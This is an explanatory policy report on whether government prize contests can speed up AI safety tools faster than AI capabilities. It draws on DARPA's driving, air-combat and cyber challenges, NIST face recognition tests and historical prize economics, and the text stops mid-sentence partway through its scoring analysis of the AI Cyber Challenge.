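# Can government challenge programs steer AI toward safety rather than raw capability?

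## What a challenge program is and what steering would mean

A challenge program is a government contest to solve a technical problem. An agency publishes a task and judging criteria, anyone who meets the entry rules may compete, and the best entries earn a reward. In an early example from 1809, Napoleon's government paid Nicolas François Appert 12,000 francs for a way to preserve food in airtight jars, the basis of modern canning, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Prize Competitions* (2020). US agencies now run such contests on AI and computer security. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, counted 27 of them in 2024, worth about $36 million, up from 17 worth $5.8 million in 2020. The Department of Defense sponsored 19 of the 27 and provided about 90% of the money.

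Some of these contests are meant to make AI safer, or to protect things that people could attack with AI. But the same contest may also make AI more powerful, and may do so before it delivers the protection. This report is about whether a government can design a contest that speeds up protection more than it speeds up the danger.

With a research grant, an agency picks a promising proposal and funds the team's work whether or not the idea succeeds. In ordinary procurement, it pays a chosen supplier to build a product to its specification. A challenge program pays for a measured result, so the agency doesn't have to guess who will achieve it. CSET points out that this moves the risk of failure onto the entrants, so the agency can set an ambitious goal, and that it lets the agency see a tool perform before deciding to buy it. The experts whom the Congressional Research Service cites regard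 contests as a complement to grants and contracts, and one of the reports it quotes says that prizes cannot replace long-term basic research.

### Parts, rewards and legal powers

Every program has the same five parts, and a designer can change each of them separately:

- the task, meaning what entrants must build or do;
- the score, meaning how judges or software rank the entries;
- the reward;
- the entry rules, meaning who may compete and with what help;
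- the conditions on release, meaning what entrants must publish, license or hand over afterwards.

The last is easy to overlook. Appert received his prize money on condition that he publish his method. Without that condition, the French army might have had preserved food before anyone else did.

Rewards come in four main forms. A prize pays a team only after its entry reaches the goal or beats its rivals. Staged funding pays selected teams early and again at each round they survive, so a university group without savings can take part. Computing time is free use of the processors or AI models that a team needs for its entry. A purchase commitment is a promise, made before a product exists, to buy a set quantity of it if it meets a specification.

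Programs often mix these, and the sums can be small. CSET describes a 2020 contest in which the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing and property agency, offered $20,000 for software to review licence agreements. The contest produced three winning tools that the agency could license. In one Army contest series on AI, a follow-on research contract is a larger attraction than the prize.

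US agencies have broad legal power to offer prizes. The general law, the U.S. Code's *Prize competitions*, dates from the America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010 and allows the head of any federal agency to award prizes that serve the agency's mission. The agency must publish the subject, eligibility rules, registration process, prize amount and basis for choosing a winner. Awards above $1 million in total need the agency head's approval, and an offer above $50 million requires 30 days' notice to Congress. Only US citizens, permanent residents and US-based companies can win cash.

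The list of things the agency must announce does not include release terms. By default, the government gains no interest in what an entrant invents unless the entrant consents in writing, though it may negotiate a licence. An agency that wants everyone to have the winning safety tool therefore has to get the entrant to agree.

The Defense Department has a separate and stronger power. The U.S. Code section *Prizes for advanced technology achievements* allows it to award a procurement contract as the prize, and the contest then satisfies the requirement for competitive bidding. Since an amendment of December 2025, a senior official must approve awards above $2 million in cash or $20 million in total value, twice the earlier limits. Congress can also order a contest on a topic of its choice. In December 2023, according to a note to the same section, Congress told the department to set up a competition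 in detecting and watermarking AI-generated content. Watermarking embeds data that identify the content as AI-made.

### Capability and safety tools

A capability is anything an AI system can do, whether it is used for good or harm. For example, the ability to find security flaws in software can help the owner fix them or a thief break in. A safety tool is a method for checking, understanding, monitoring or limiting an AI system, or for repairing systems that AI can be used to attack.

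Much of what follows concerns three kinds of safety tool. Verification means showing by proof or exhaustive checking that a system meets a stated requirement, for instance that the software in a drug pump can never deliver more than the maximum dose. Interpretability means working out from a model's internals why it behaves as it does. For example, a researcher might find that a model rejects loan applications because of an internal signal that tracks the applicant's postcode. Monitoring means watching a system in use, as when a second program reads every command an AI agent issues and halts the agent if it tries to copy a password file. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for monitoring whole groups of AI agents so that defenders can spot coordinated misuse campaigns. It also calls for tools that favour defenders and faster repair of flaws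 in critical infrastructure.

Some of these tools suit contests much better than others. A proof either passes a checker or fails, but an explanation of a model's behaviour can be persuasive and wrong. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that safety research in general may be harder to speed up than capability research because safety is harder to measure. This is an added problem for contests, which need a measurement to pick a winner.

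### Differential technology development

The modern idea that governments should care about the order in which technologies arrive goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom argued that nobody can reliably ban a technology with large commercial potential, and that for some technologies a single breach of the ban could be fatal. But he thought people could influence how fast different technologies develop, and so perhaps which comes first. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies, and he called this policy differential technological development. His main example was nanotechnology, where he wanted defences in place before many independent powers could build the weapons. He called the gap between the arrival of the weapons and the defences a "period of vulnerability".

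Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, recast the proposal as guidance for research funders and regulators, using the switch to low-emission energy as their model. They advise looking across a whole set of related technologies, delaying those that raise a risk, and favouring those that make the risky technology safer, defend against it or replace it. Anders Sandberg, one of the co-authors, gives an example of each favoured type in his chapter *Differential Technology Development*. Electronic locks make nuclear weapons themselves safer, seat belts protect passengers without changing the car, and clean energy does the job of fossil fuel with less harm. The approach is demanding because its users must foresee what a technology will do and also be able to change its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues find both "sometimes viable", which seems about the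 right level of confidence.

A challenge program can carry out only the accelerating half of this policy. Sandberg argues that new money for a field meets less resistance than a ban, and that one willing funder can start a project, while a ban needs nearly everyone to comply. He expects acceleration to work best where the protective technology acts directly on the problem, where people can judge success by uncontroversial criteria, and where a technical core already exists to improve. He is more doubtful about general-purpose technologies such as AI, whose effects are mixed and hard to predict. Automatic repair of software flaws meets his conditions fairly well. Interpretability meets them less well, and I suspect most of its practitioners would agree.

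Critics have raised several objections to the idea. Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, doubts that people can tell which technologies are protective. For example, many analysts thought Ronald Reagan's missile shield would tempt its owner to strike first, even though it looked purely defensive. Nielsen also disputes Bostrom's claim that superintelligent AI would shorten the period of vulnerability to nanotechnology, since it would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. IFP, a US think tank that largely shares Bostrom's logic, objects that the original idea considers only risks, not what people lose when useful technology comes late. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that defence would have to work in every domain where AI could enable mass harm, and considers that unlikely.

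### The exposure period and the test

Nielsen's objection is strongest when people sort technologies into good and bad by their labels. Comparing the dates when a dangerous capability and the safeguard against it come into use avoids some of this problem. The exposure period is the time during which the capability is in use and the safeguard is not. A program steers toward safety if it makes that period shorter than it would have been without the program.

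Suppose the program brings the capability forward by *a* months and the safeguard forward by *b* months. If the exposure period would have lasted *E* months, it now lasts

*E* + *a* − *b*

months, for as long as that figure stays above zero. So the program shortens the exposure only if *b* exceeds *a*.

In a hypothetical case with no challenge program, criminals start using AI to break into the control systems of water plants in January 2029, and the plants start running an automatic repair tool in January 2031, so they are exposed for 24 months. A contest for repair tools would bring the tool forward by ten months, to March 2030. It would also teach people a good deal about finding flaws, which would bring the attacks forward by four months, to September 2028. The exposure would then fall to 18 months. If the contest instead brought the tool forward by four months and the attacks forward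 by ten, the exposure would grow to 30 months, even though the plants would still get the tool earlier than without the contest.

That last result is the reason for using two numbers. An agency can truthfully report that its contest produced a safeguard ahead of time and still have left people worse protected. In computer security, *a* is unlikely to be zero. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats how to tilt the balance toward safety as an open question, and warns that work on AI defences, such as tools for detecting software flaws, may also speed up attacks. The AI Cyber Challenge, a US contest in finding and repairing such flaws, faced this problem. Safety research can also speed up AI in general, though less directly.

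Both dates refer to use, which matters a great deal for the safeguard because a winning entry that nobody installs has a *b* of zero. Sandberg notes that the US military resisted electronic locks on its nuclear weapons for years after the locks became mandatory, and may have set the codes to a row of zeros.

Bostrom called developments that advance offence and defence equally neutral for security, with an exception for countries "we identify as responsible", which gain an edge over their enemies. If *a* and *b* are equal, the exposure period starts sooner but stays the same length. That leaves less time to prepare other protections, such as laws and trained staff, but any benefits of the technology also come sooner, and IFP wants those counted.

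The test deliberately measures only time, not how much damage each month of exposure does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a similar inequality to compare the interval between important AI advances with the time society needs to respond. It notes that a shortfall in response time does not show that safeguards are inadequate, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or developers may hold a system back until controls are ready. In some cases, there is also no exposure to shorten. For example, engineers are preparing encryption that can withstand quantum computers before anyone has a quantum computer able to break today's codes. If they finish in time, a further contest could only widen the safety margin.

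### The date nobody sees

After a program ends, an observer can find out when the capability and the safeguard came into use, but those dates alone don't determine *a* or *b*. Each is the gap between the actual date and the date on which the capability or safeguard would have come into use without the program, which no one can observe.

A small change in the guess can reverse the verdict. In the water-plant case, suppose a company had been building its own repair tool and would have had it running in the plants by June 2030. The contest then brought the safeguard forward by three months, instead of the ten guessed earlier. Because it also gave the attackers four months, it lengthened the exposure by one month, even though every observable event is the same as before.

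Claims of acceleration often rest on a looser comparison, with the normal pace of development. IFP credits Operation Warp Speed, the US program for Covid vaccines, with producing a vaccine in nine months, more than ten times the normal speed. But the normal speed is a poor estimate of how fast drug companies would have worked in 2020 without the program, given the pandemic and enormous demand. Warp Speed very probably saved time, though the ratio doesn't measure how much.

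Official records provide limited evidence of what a contest changed. The U.S. Code requires a report every two years on contests under the general prize law, including why a contest was preferable to a grant or contract and how it advanced the agency's mission. It does not require an estimate of when the same result would have arrived without the contest. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2020 that, according to experts, few prize competitions had been systematically evaluated, and that some people take the award of a prize as evidence of success.

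Evaluators can still use some indirect evidence. Signs that teams were working on the problem before the announcement, or that rival tools appeared at about the same time without government money, suggest a small *b*. Attackers picking up a method soon after entrants publish it suggests a larger *a*. The test needs only the difference between *b* and *a*, so if AI as a whole moves faster than expected and brings both dates forward equally, even a large error in the estimated dates cancels out.

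## What earlier contests sped up: driving, air combat and face recognition

Between 2004 and 2007 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held three races for vehicles that drove themselves. Congress wanted a third of the military's ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015, and the agency hoped to recruit people who had never worked for it. The first race was a prize in its simplest form. DARPA's *Rules* offered $1 million to the fastest team to finish within ten hours, with nothing for second place and no promise of a contract. No vehicle got further than about 7.5 miles. DARPA (2014) and Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007) give most of the figures for what followed:

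| Race | Course and time limit | Cash prizes | Starters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of desert, 10 hours | $1 million, unclaimed | 15 | None finished |
| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert, 10 hours | $2 million | 23 | 5 finished, 4 of them in time |
| November 2007 | 60 miles of mock city streets with traffic, 6 hours | $2 million, $1 million and $500,000 | 11 | 6 finished |

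### The driving races

The second race drew applications from 195 teams, 160 of them new. According to its report to Congress (DARPA, 2006), the agency cut the field to 23 by watching videos, visiting 118 teams to see their vehicles drive a short course, and running an eight-day qualifying event. It closed the area around the desert route ten weeks before the race and gave each team the route only two hours before its start. The route was therefore a held-out test, meaning one that entrants never see before scoring, so teams could not tune their vehicles to that road. Every team also had to submit a technical paper on its design, which DARPA published.

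Stanford University's car won in just under seven hours, about eleven minutes ahead of the runner-up. All but one of the 23 finalists beat the best distance of 2004, but the median finalist covered only 26 of the 132 miles. DARPA spent about $7.8 million running the event, nearly four times the prize. Teams had to find their own money because the rules barred them from charging expenses to a government contract. Stanford's funders included Volkswagen, a venture capital firm and a drinks company.

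DARPA changed both the reward and the scoring for its 2007 contest. DARPA (2006) announced that selected teams could get up to $1 million each for development, in return for limited government rights to use the technology, while other teams could still enter at their own expense. According to New Atlas, DARPA's legal authority to pay cash prizes lapsed, and the agency planned to award trophies instead until a senior defence official approved the money.

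The new score mattered more for safety. Vehicles now had to merge into traffic, take turns at junctions and pass parked cars, and 150 officials judged them against the California driver's handbook. Carnegie Mellon University's car won on a combination of time and obedience to the rules. The standard was still loose, because the cars from MIT and Cornell collided at low speed and both went on to finish.

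People who took part in the races went on to work together on self-driving cars. Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, started Google's self-driving car project in 2009, and Chris Urmson of the Carnegie Mellon team joined him. The project became the robotaxi company Waymo. Shift Magazine's *Self-Driving DNA* (2019) traced a family tree of companies whose leaders came from the races, including Waymo, Zoox, Nuro and Argo AI. Brian Pierce, then a DARPA office director, made the same point to Defense Media Network, and its article said that recruiting this new community was perhaps more important than the finishes.

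Equipment also spread between teams. In 2005 a small team from Morgan Hill, California, built a rotating sensor with 64 lasers that measured distances in every direction. The team founder's company, Velodyne, sold the design, and most of the 2007 finishers carried one of the sensors.

The army got less than it had hoped for. Oshkosh, a truck maker whose vehicle finished the 2005 race, transferred its system to a military supply truck within months. But SPIE's *DARPA Challenges Drive Dual-Use Innovation* acknowledges that the goal of making a third of combat vehicles unmanned by 2015 was not met. Taxi companies became the main users of the technology, though they had no part in setting the task.

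The races very probably brought driverless cars forward, but any estimate of how many months or years they saved would be a guess. DARPA's report to Congress stresses that within 19 months teams went from covering 5% of the route to finishing it. Like the figure for Operation Warp Speed, that comparison doesn't account for progress that would have happened anyway. Carnegie Mellon researchers had crossed the United States in 1995 in a car whose computer did about 98% of the steering, so the core technology existed well before the prize. But the Stanford team formed in July 2004, a month after DARPA opened the second contest, which suggests that the contest caused at least that effort. DARPA conceded in its ten-year review that the effects are not easy to quantify.

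The driving contests also advanced technology beyond driving. DARPA told Congress that every vehicle in the 2005 race was mechanically able to finish, and that the contest was largely about software, especially software that learned to tell passable ground from impassable. The agency expected the success of this software to influence other areas of machine learning. That influence was a bonus for a military research agency but could be a drawback in a safety contest.

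### How long proof of safe driving took

A race can show that a car is able to drive, but it says very little about how often the car will kill someone. American drivers are involved in roughly one death per 100 million miles. If a driverless car had exactly that death rate, the chance of its covering *n* miles without a death would be

*e*^(−*n* / 100 million)

and this falls to 5% only when *n* reaches about 300 million. So a fleet would need some 300 million miles without a single death before anyone could say, with the usual 95% confidence, that it was safer than human drivers in this respect. The six finishers of 2007 drove about 360 miles between them in the final.

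Companies had to collect that evidence on public roads, where other people shared the risk. In March 2018 a test car run by Uber, which had hired dozens of robotics staff from Carnegie Mellon, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that the software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and that the car's human supervisor had been looking at a phone.

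Waymo's researchers published their first large comparison with human drivers in December 2023, sixteen years after the last race. Over 7.1 million driverless miles, their cars had about 85% fewer crashes causing injury than the human benchmark. A 2025 comparison over 56.7 million miles also favoured the cars. These comparisons are good evidence about injuries, which are common enough to count, but 56.7 million miles is well short of the 300 million calculated above for deaths alone.

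The races caused only part of this delay. Companies first had to build cars good enough to drive millions of miles on their own, and no contest in 2007 could have supplied those miles. But DARPA could have paid for cheaper evidence, such as a shared set of dangerous traffic situations for testing every company's software. It gave the prize for finishing instead, and the companies that hired the finishers each developed their own argument that their cars were safe.

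### Air combat, first simulated and then real

In August 2020 DARPA held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials. Programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters against one another at close range, using only guns. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot five rounds to none.

The conditions favoured the software. The simulator gave each program its opponent's exact position, which no real sensor can do. Heron's program also often used head-on gun attacks, which training rules forbid for human pilots because the two aircraft may collide. The scoring allowed these attacks and a simulated collision could not kill anyone, so the team had no reason to train its program to avoid them.

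DARPA then tested AI programs in flight on the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software could fly it. The programs first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 they flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, at times within 2,000 feet of it. The programs now had to follow flight-safety rules. Safety pilots on board were ready to take over, but DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights. Over 21 flights, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

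The first dogfight under safety rules thus came about three years after the simulated win. Some of that time went on the aircraft and on ordinary engineering, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure how long safety took. But the same agency left collision risk out of the score in simulation, where a crash could hurt no one, and imposed limits when it put people in the aircraft. As with driving, industry acquired the talent early. Shield AI, a maker of military drones, bought Heron in 2021, before any of these flights.

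### Face recognition and the errors that an average hides

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, ran the Face Recognition Grand Challenge from 2004 to 2006. The challenge had no large cash prize and relied on shared data and published results to attract entrants. A face recognition system can fail to match two photographs of the same person, or it can match photographs of different people. Making the system stricter reduces false matches but increases missed ones, so NIST fixed the rate of false matches at one in 1,000 and counted the matches that systems missed.

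In 2002 the best systems missed about 20% at that setting. NIST set a target of 2%, and in its independent 2006 test the best systems missed about 1%. Better algorithms account for only part of the gain. The 2006 test used very detailed photographs taken in controlled light, and NIST also credited better cameras and a better understanding of lighting.

The target was an overall error rate, so a system could reach it while making many more mistakes on some groups of people than on others. NIST had reason to suspect this, because its 2002 test had found that systems identified men more reliably than women. In December 2019, NIST published a thorough measurement of 189 algorithms. Many of them produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, and false matches were generally more common for women than for men. Some algorithms from Asian developers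 showed no such gap between Asian and white faces, which points to the choice of training photographs as a likely cause. A false match can lead the police to the wrong person, so for the people affected this was a safety failure that thirteen years of falling average error had not removed.

The best evidence on whether vendors respond to such measurements comes from outside NIST. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The products were wrong about darker-skinned women between 21% and 35% of the time. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test later that year, the error rate had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4% for Face++ and 17% for IBM. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, and found error rates of 31% and 23%.

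The two extra companies, Amazon and Kairos, are a rough control group. If the whole industry had been improving at the same pace, they should have done better too. The comparison is weak because it involves only five companies and nobody had measured these two earlier. The three companies named in the first audit may also have tuned their products to a test they knew about, a problem that any scoring rule for safety tools has to address. Still, errors this large fell within about a year of the first audit's publication, so vendors evidently could have fixed much of the problem sooner.

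### What economists have measured about prizes

The contests so far have no proper comparison with a world without them. A much older series of prizes comes closer to having one. From 1839 the Royal Agricultural Society of England held a yearly show at which its engineers tested ploughs, reapers and steam engines, often on working farms, and awarded cash and medals. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, collected the records of a century of shows, with 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards, and matched them with British patents.

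The Society announced its prizes a year ahead, so the economists could ask whether patents rose in a field when a prize was due there. They divided inventions into twelve fields and estimated an equation of roughly this form for each field and year:

expected patents = exp(*β*₁ × money + *β*₂ × medals + field + year + trend)

Here "money" is the logarithm of the cash on offer and "medals" is the number of medals. The "field" term accounts for lasting differences between fields, such as ploughs always attracting more patents than dairy machines. The "year" term accounts for anything that affected all fields at once, such as a cut in patent fees, and the "trend" term allows each field to grow or decline at its own pace. The remaining variation is the rise or fall in a field's patents as prizes came and went. Because of the exponential, each additional medal multiplies the expected number of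 patents by the same factor.

Between 1856 and 1872, the Society rotated its prizes through three groups of machinery on a fixed three-year cycle that it had set in 1855. Without the fixed cycle, the Society could still have chosen fields in which invention was already growing rapidly, and patents would have risen alongside prizes without the prizes causing the rise. Inventive activity is unlikely to have followed the same cycle by chance.

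In those years, an additional medal was associated with about 8% more patents in the field, a gold medal with 12% to 16% more, and a doubling of the cash with less than 1% more. The economists also looked at patents whose owners later paid £50 to renew them, a sign that the invention was worth something. An additional medal was associated with 18% more of these, though the estimate was sensitive to whether the equation included cash prizes.

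Over the full century, prizes attracted entries but had no statistically reliable effect on patents, which complicates the argument that prizes increase invention. If the Society had been choosing fields that were already busy, the effect should be larger in the years without rotation, but those years show none. Inventors may have needed the longer notice that rotation gave them, and the positive result may also be partly a quirk of seventeen years of data. That result supports the claim that prizes can increase invention, but not a forecast of how much a modern contest would achieve.

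Brunt and colleagues then asked whether the prizes produced more invention or merely moved inventors between fields. Of the 705 people who entered contests in the rotation years, 454 entered more than once, and 95 of those changed field. Repeat entrants were not reliably more likely to change when the new field had a prize. Patents in prize fields also rose among inventors who never entered the shows, perhaps because they learned from the prizes where farmers wanted better machines. Brunt and colleagues conclude that redirected effort cannot explain the increase.

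On their evidence, prizes raised invention in the chosen fields without a detectable loss elsewhere. This also changed the direction of invention as a whole, since those fields then made up a larger share of it. If a safety contest worked the same way, an agency could get more safety work without pulling researchers away from capability work. But it could not count on the contest to slow capability work, and anything that safety research contributed to capability would add to what companies were already doing.

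The economists also could not rule out that inventors who knew when their field's turn would come held back finished designs until then. If so, a contest with a predictable schedule could delay a safety tool. The economists add that inventors may have patented more just to protect designs they were about to show in public.

The prizes averaged about a third of the price of a single machine of the winning type, and manufacturers complained that even winners did not recover their costs. Winners benefited instead from the Society's approval, which they could advertise to farmers. A safety contest can offer something similar only if the entrants' customers value safety and trust the judges.

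Other historical research is less encouraging. *Prestige and Profit* matched several thousand prizes from another British institution, the Royal Society of Arts, with patent records for 1750 to 1850. Inventors with a marketable product mostly took out a patent and ignored the prize, partly because the Society refused for a time to reward patented inventions. Khan, in *Inventing Prizes*, warns that famous success stories about prizes, such as the British reward for finding longitude at sea, may be misleading. Together with the farm shows, this suggests that a prize adds most where buyers pay little for the result. Some safety tools fit that description, since few customers would pay for an explanation of why a model behaves as it does, although a company can sell a program that finds software flaws.

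The privately run Progressive Automotive X Prize tried to fill a gap of this kind. Drivers do not pay for most of the harm from their carbon emissions, so carmakers have too little reason to cut emissions. The prize offered $10 million for clean cars that could travel more than 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of petrol and be manufactured on a commercial scale, according to MIT News' *Innovation prizes*. Xconomy's *We Can Get There From Here* reports that 111 teams entered 136 vehicles and that three winners shared the money in 2010. None of the winning designs became a mass-market car.

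Fiona Murray of MIT and her co-authors studied this contest through observation, interviews and surveys. They found that defining a winning car and governing the contest were much harder than economic theory assumes, and that entrants had many motives besides the cash. They explain how a prize operates from the inside, but they don't compare the entrants with similar engineers who had no prize to aim at. Their study therefore doesn't establish whether the contest created new work on efficient cars or attracted existing projects.

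### Safety followed the score

In driving, air combat and face recognition, people and money moved toward whatever earned a good result, and the measured quantity improved within a few years. Safety improved where someone measured or required it, as with obedience to traffic law in 2007, separation between aircraft in 2023, and error rates for darker-skinned women after the 2018 audit. Greater capability did not automatically bring these improvements. An agency that wants a contest to produce a safety tool should therefore score the safety property itself from the first round. Where the harm is as rare as a fatal crash, the agency must also fund testing long after someone has won.

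## How the AI Cyber Challenge paid for repair

In August 2016, seven computer systems attacked one another's software for about nine hours with no human help in the Las Vegas final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge. The contest had begun with more than 100 teams. Each team had built a cyber reasoning system, software that finds, proves and repairs security flaws by itself. Communications of the ACM gave the contest's budget as $55 million, of which just under $4 million was prize money.

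The organisers wrote programs for the contest, hid flaws in them and gave every system copies to run. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, describe the scoring, which they helped to design. In each of the 96 rounds, a system's score for each program was

availability × security × evaluation

Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and dropped when the program slowed down or stopped working. Security was 2 if the program withstood every attack in that round and 1 if any succeeded. Evaluation rose from 1 to 2 as the system successfully attacked more rivals.

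This formula gave only a weak incentive to repair. Installing a repaired program took it offline for a round, so its score for that round fell to zero. If a system made no attacks and a rival broke into its program every round, it earned 1 point a round by doing nothing. If it repaired the program, it lost one of those points and then earned 2 a round, so it was level after one more round and ahead after that. But if no rival had found the flaw, the system was already earning 2 a round, and a repair gained nothing unless it blocked a later attack. Against an idle opponent, a system that only attacked scored 4, the same as one that both attacked and repaired. One team put endless loops in its attacks to slow its rivals' programs and cut their availability.

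The AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025 with the US health research agency ARPA-H, kept the autonomous systems but no longer had them attack each other. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account in *SoK*. They include some of the organisers and the leader of the winning team, so they know the rules at first hand but aren't neutral about the contest's merits.

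Entrants now worked on real open-source software written in C and Java. The 2016 programs had existed only for the contest, so repairing them protected nobody. Entrants could also use large language models, which had not been available in 2016. Every system received the same software and scored points by finding and fixing its flaws, and entrants no longer attacked each other's machines.

### From 42 teams to a six-day final

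For the semifinal in August 2024, DARPA tested the entries on five widely used projects, including the Linux kernel and the web server Nginx. The organisers had planted flaws, called synthetic vulnerabilities, in the code. Zhang and colleagues count 42 competing teams, while DARPA (2024) reported testing nearly 40 systems, so a few teams may not have submitted one. Seven teams advanced to the final. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) also required them to beat a baseline of the best publicly available tools, which reduced the risk of paying for something that already existed.

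The finalists then took part in three compulsory practice rounds, in April, May and June 2025, which had more software and larger budgets each time but did not count toward the result. As in the final, teams lost access to their systems once a round began. Afterwards, they could study the logs and fix what had gone wrong. Zhang and colleagues credit the practice with preventing failures in the final, although several systems still broke down partway through it.

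The scored round opened on 26 June 2025, and the systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers sent out 53 tasks in batches. Some gave a system 12 hours to search a whole project, and others gave it six hours to check a recent code change, as a maintainer might before accepting it. Only 48 tasks counted toward the score, and they contained 63 planted flaws. The organisers wrote most of these by hand so that the answers would not be in a language model's training data. Eight tasks had no planted flaw, so systems had to look for real flaws that nobody had reported. DARPA disclosed none of the software in advance, which made the final a held-out test, like the desert route in 2005.

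For the scored round, each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for language models. If a team overspent either budget, its later entries earned nothing. DARPA's slides, *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, put total spending at $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. That is 38% of the $945,000 available to the seven teams, so the budgets probably limited few of them.

### Prize money and donated credits

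The rules offered $29.5 million in three stages:

| Stage | Prizes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Design papers by small businesses, March 2024 | 7 of $1 million | $7 million |
| Semifinal, August 2024 | 7 of $2 million | $14 million |
| Final, August 2025 | $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million | $8.5 million |

DARPA committed 71% of the AI Cyber Challenge's prize money before the scored final began. A small company could win $1 million for a good design and spend it on building the system, whereas teams in DARPA's 2005 driverless-car race had to find their own funding.

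After the final, DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million, or $200,000 for each finalist. According to The Record's *DARPA announces $4 million winner of AI code review competition* (2025), teams would receive it only if they showed they had deployed their technology in critical infrastructure projects. This was the only reward that depended directly on use, and made up less than 5% of the total.

OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation that advised the organisers, puts the prize pot at $30.5 million. The extra $1.4 million does not explain the difference between that and DARPA's itemised figure, which is safer to use.

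Accounts of what the AI companies donated differ more widely. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave $350,000 in model credits for the final ($50,000 per team), plus $5,000 per team for the semifinal. CyberScoop reported that Microsoft also gave $350,000, and Axios reported that each of the four companies gave more than $1 million.

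DARPA's figures are the most plausible. Three donations of $350,000 add up to $1.05 million, so Axios may have mistaken the total for each company's share. DARPA says Microsoft provided cloud credits only for the semifinal, and according to DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), the organisers paid for cloud computing in the final. On these figures, each finalist received $150,000 in model credits, three times what it could spend in the scored round. The rest presumably went on development and practice.

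The donations were small compared with the prizes, but the companies had another reason to be interested. The same guide lists adapting AI models to security work among the contest's aims, so DARPA intended some gain in capability from the start.

### What earned points

Teams could score with four kinds of entry:

| Entry | What the system had to supply | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | An input that triggers a flaw and so shows that it is real | 2, falling to 1 |
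| Patch | A change to the code that removes a flaw and keeps the program working | 6, falling to 3 |
| Report assessment | A verdict on whether a given report of a flaw is correct | 1, falling to 0.5 |
| Bundle | A statement of which proof, patch and report concern the same flaw | Up to 7 if correct, down to −7 if wrong |

The first three lost value with time. The organisers multiplied an entry's full points by

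0.5 + (time left) / (2 × total time)

so an immediate entry earned everything and one at the deadline earned half. For an assessment, the clock started when the organisers sent out the report.

A correct bundle earned half the combined points of its proof and patch, plus 1 point for linking a report to the proof and 2 for linking it to the patch. The maximum was therefore ½ × (2 + 6) + 1 + 2 = 7 points. The organisers sent out only 13 reports, five of them false, so most flaws had no report to link and their bundles could earn at most 4. If any link was wrong, the team lost the bundle's value. Zhang and colleagues explain that a correct link saves a software maintainer's time, while a wrong one wastes it.

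DARPA (2025) described repairing a flaw as worth three times as much as finding one, but the points for bundling the two made the difference larger. A team that only proved a flaw earned 2 points, while a team that also repaired it and linked the two entries earned 12 (2 + 6 + 4).

A patch scored only if the patched program compiled, passed its functional tests and withstood every crashing input that any team or the organisers had for that flaw. Suppose a program crashes on any image wider than 10,000 pixels, and a team has shown this with an image 12,000 pixels wide. A patch that rejects only images exactly 12,000 pixels wide would stop the team's input, but a rival's 15,000-pixel image would still crash the program, so the patch would not score. Trail of Bits, the security firm that came second, welcomed this rule in *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) as an incentive to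 fix the underlying cause. DARPA also threatened to disqualify teams for sham repairs, such as fixing a memory error by deleting every instruction that frees memory.

Some rivalry remained. According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), a team's crashing inputs could defeat other teams' patches and lower their accuracy. But the team earned no extra points for this, and its inputs helped the judges reject weak repairs.

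### The penalty for mistakes

The organisers then multiplied a team's points on each task by an accuracy factor, which Zhang and colleagues give in their appendix as

1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

Here *r* is the number of correct entries divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones. Incorrect entries included proofs that did not work, patches that fixed nothing or duplicated another patch, and wrong assessments and links. Neither repeated valid proofs nor patches that failed only the functional tests counted against a team.

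At 90% accuracy the factor is 0.9999, at 50% it is 0.9375 and at 40% it is 0.8704. A team could get half its entries wrong and lose only about 6% of its points. Zhang and colleagues say the organisers wanted to tolerate reasonable errors so that teams would try new methods, while penalising spam heavily.

The formula barely penalized a single wrong guess. A team that had proved, repaired and linked one flaw at full value would have three correct entries and 12 points. If it then submitted a worthless patch for another suspected flaw, *r* would fall to 3/4 and the team would lose about 0.05 points. If the patch worked, the team would gain at least 3 points, even at the deadline. A guess with a 2% chance of success was therefore worth submitting, although few volunteer maintainers would want to read fifty patches to find one that works.

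Repeated guessing drew a much larger penalty. Ten worthless patches on the same task would have cut the team's 12 points to 7.8. The penalty also affected the final ranking. Theori, a US and South Korean team, lost 16.3 points to it and finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits.

### Ten flaws found or three repaired

Suppose one team proves ten flaws and repairs none. Another proves only three, but repairs all of them and links each patch to its proof. Every entry is correct, and the organisers have sent out no reports. The result depends partly on timing:

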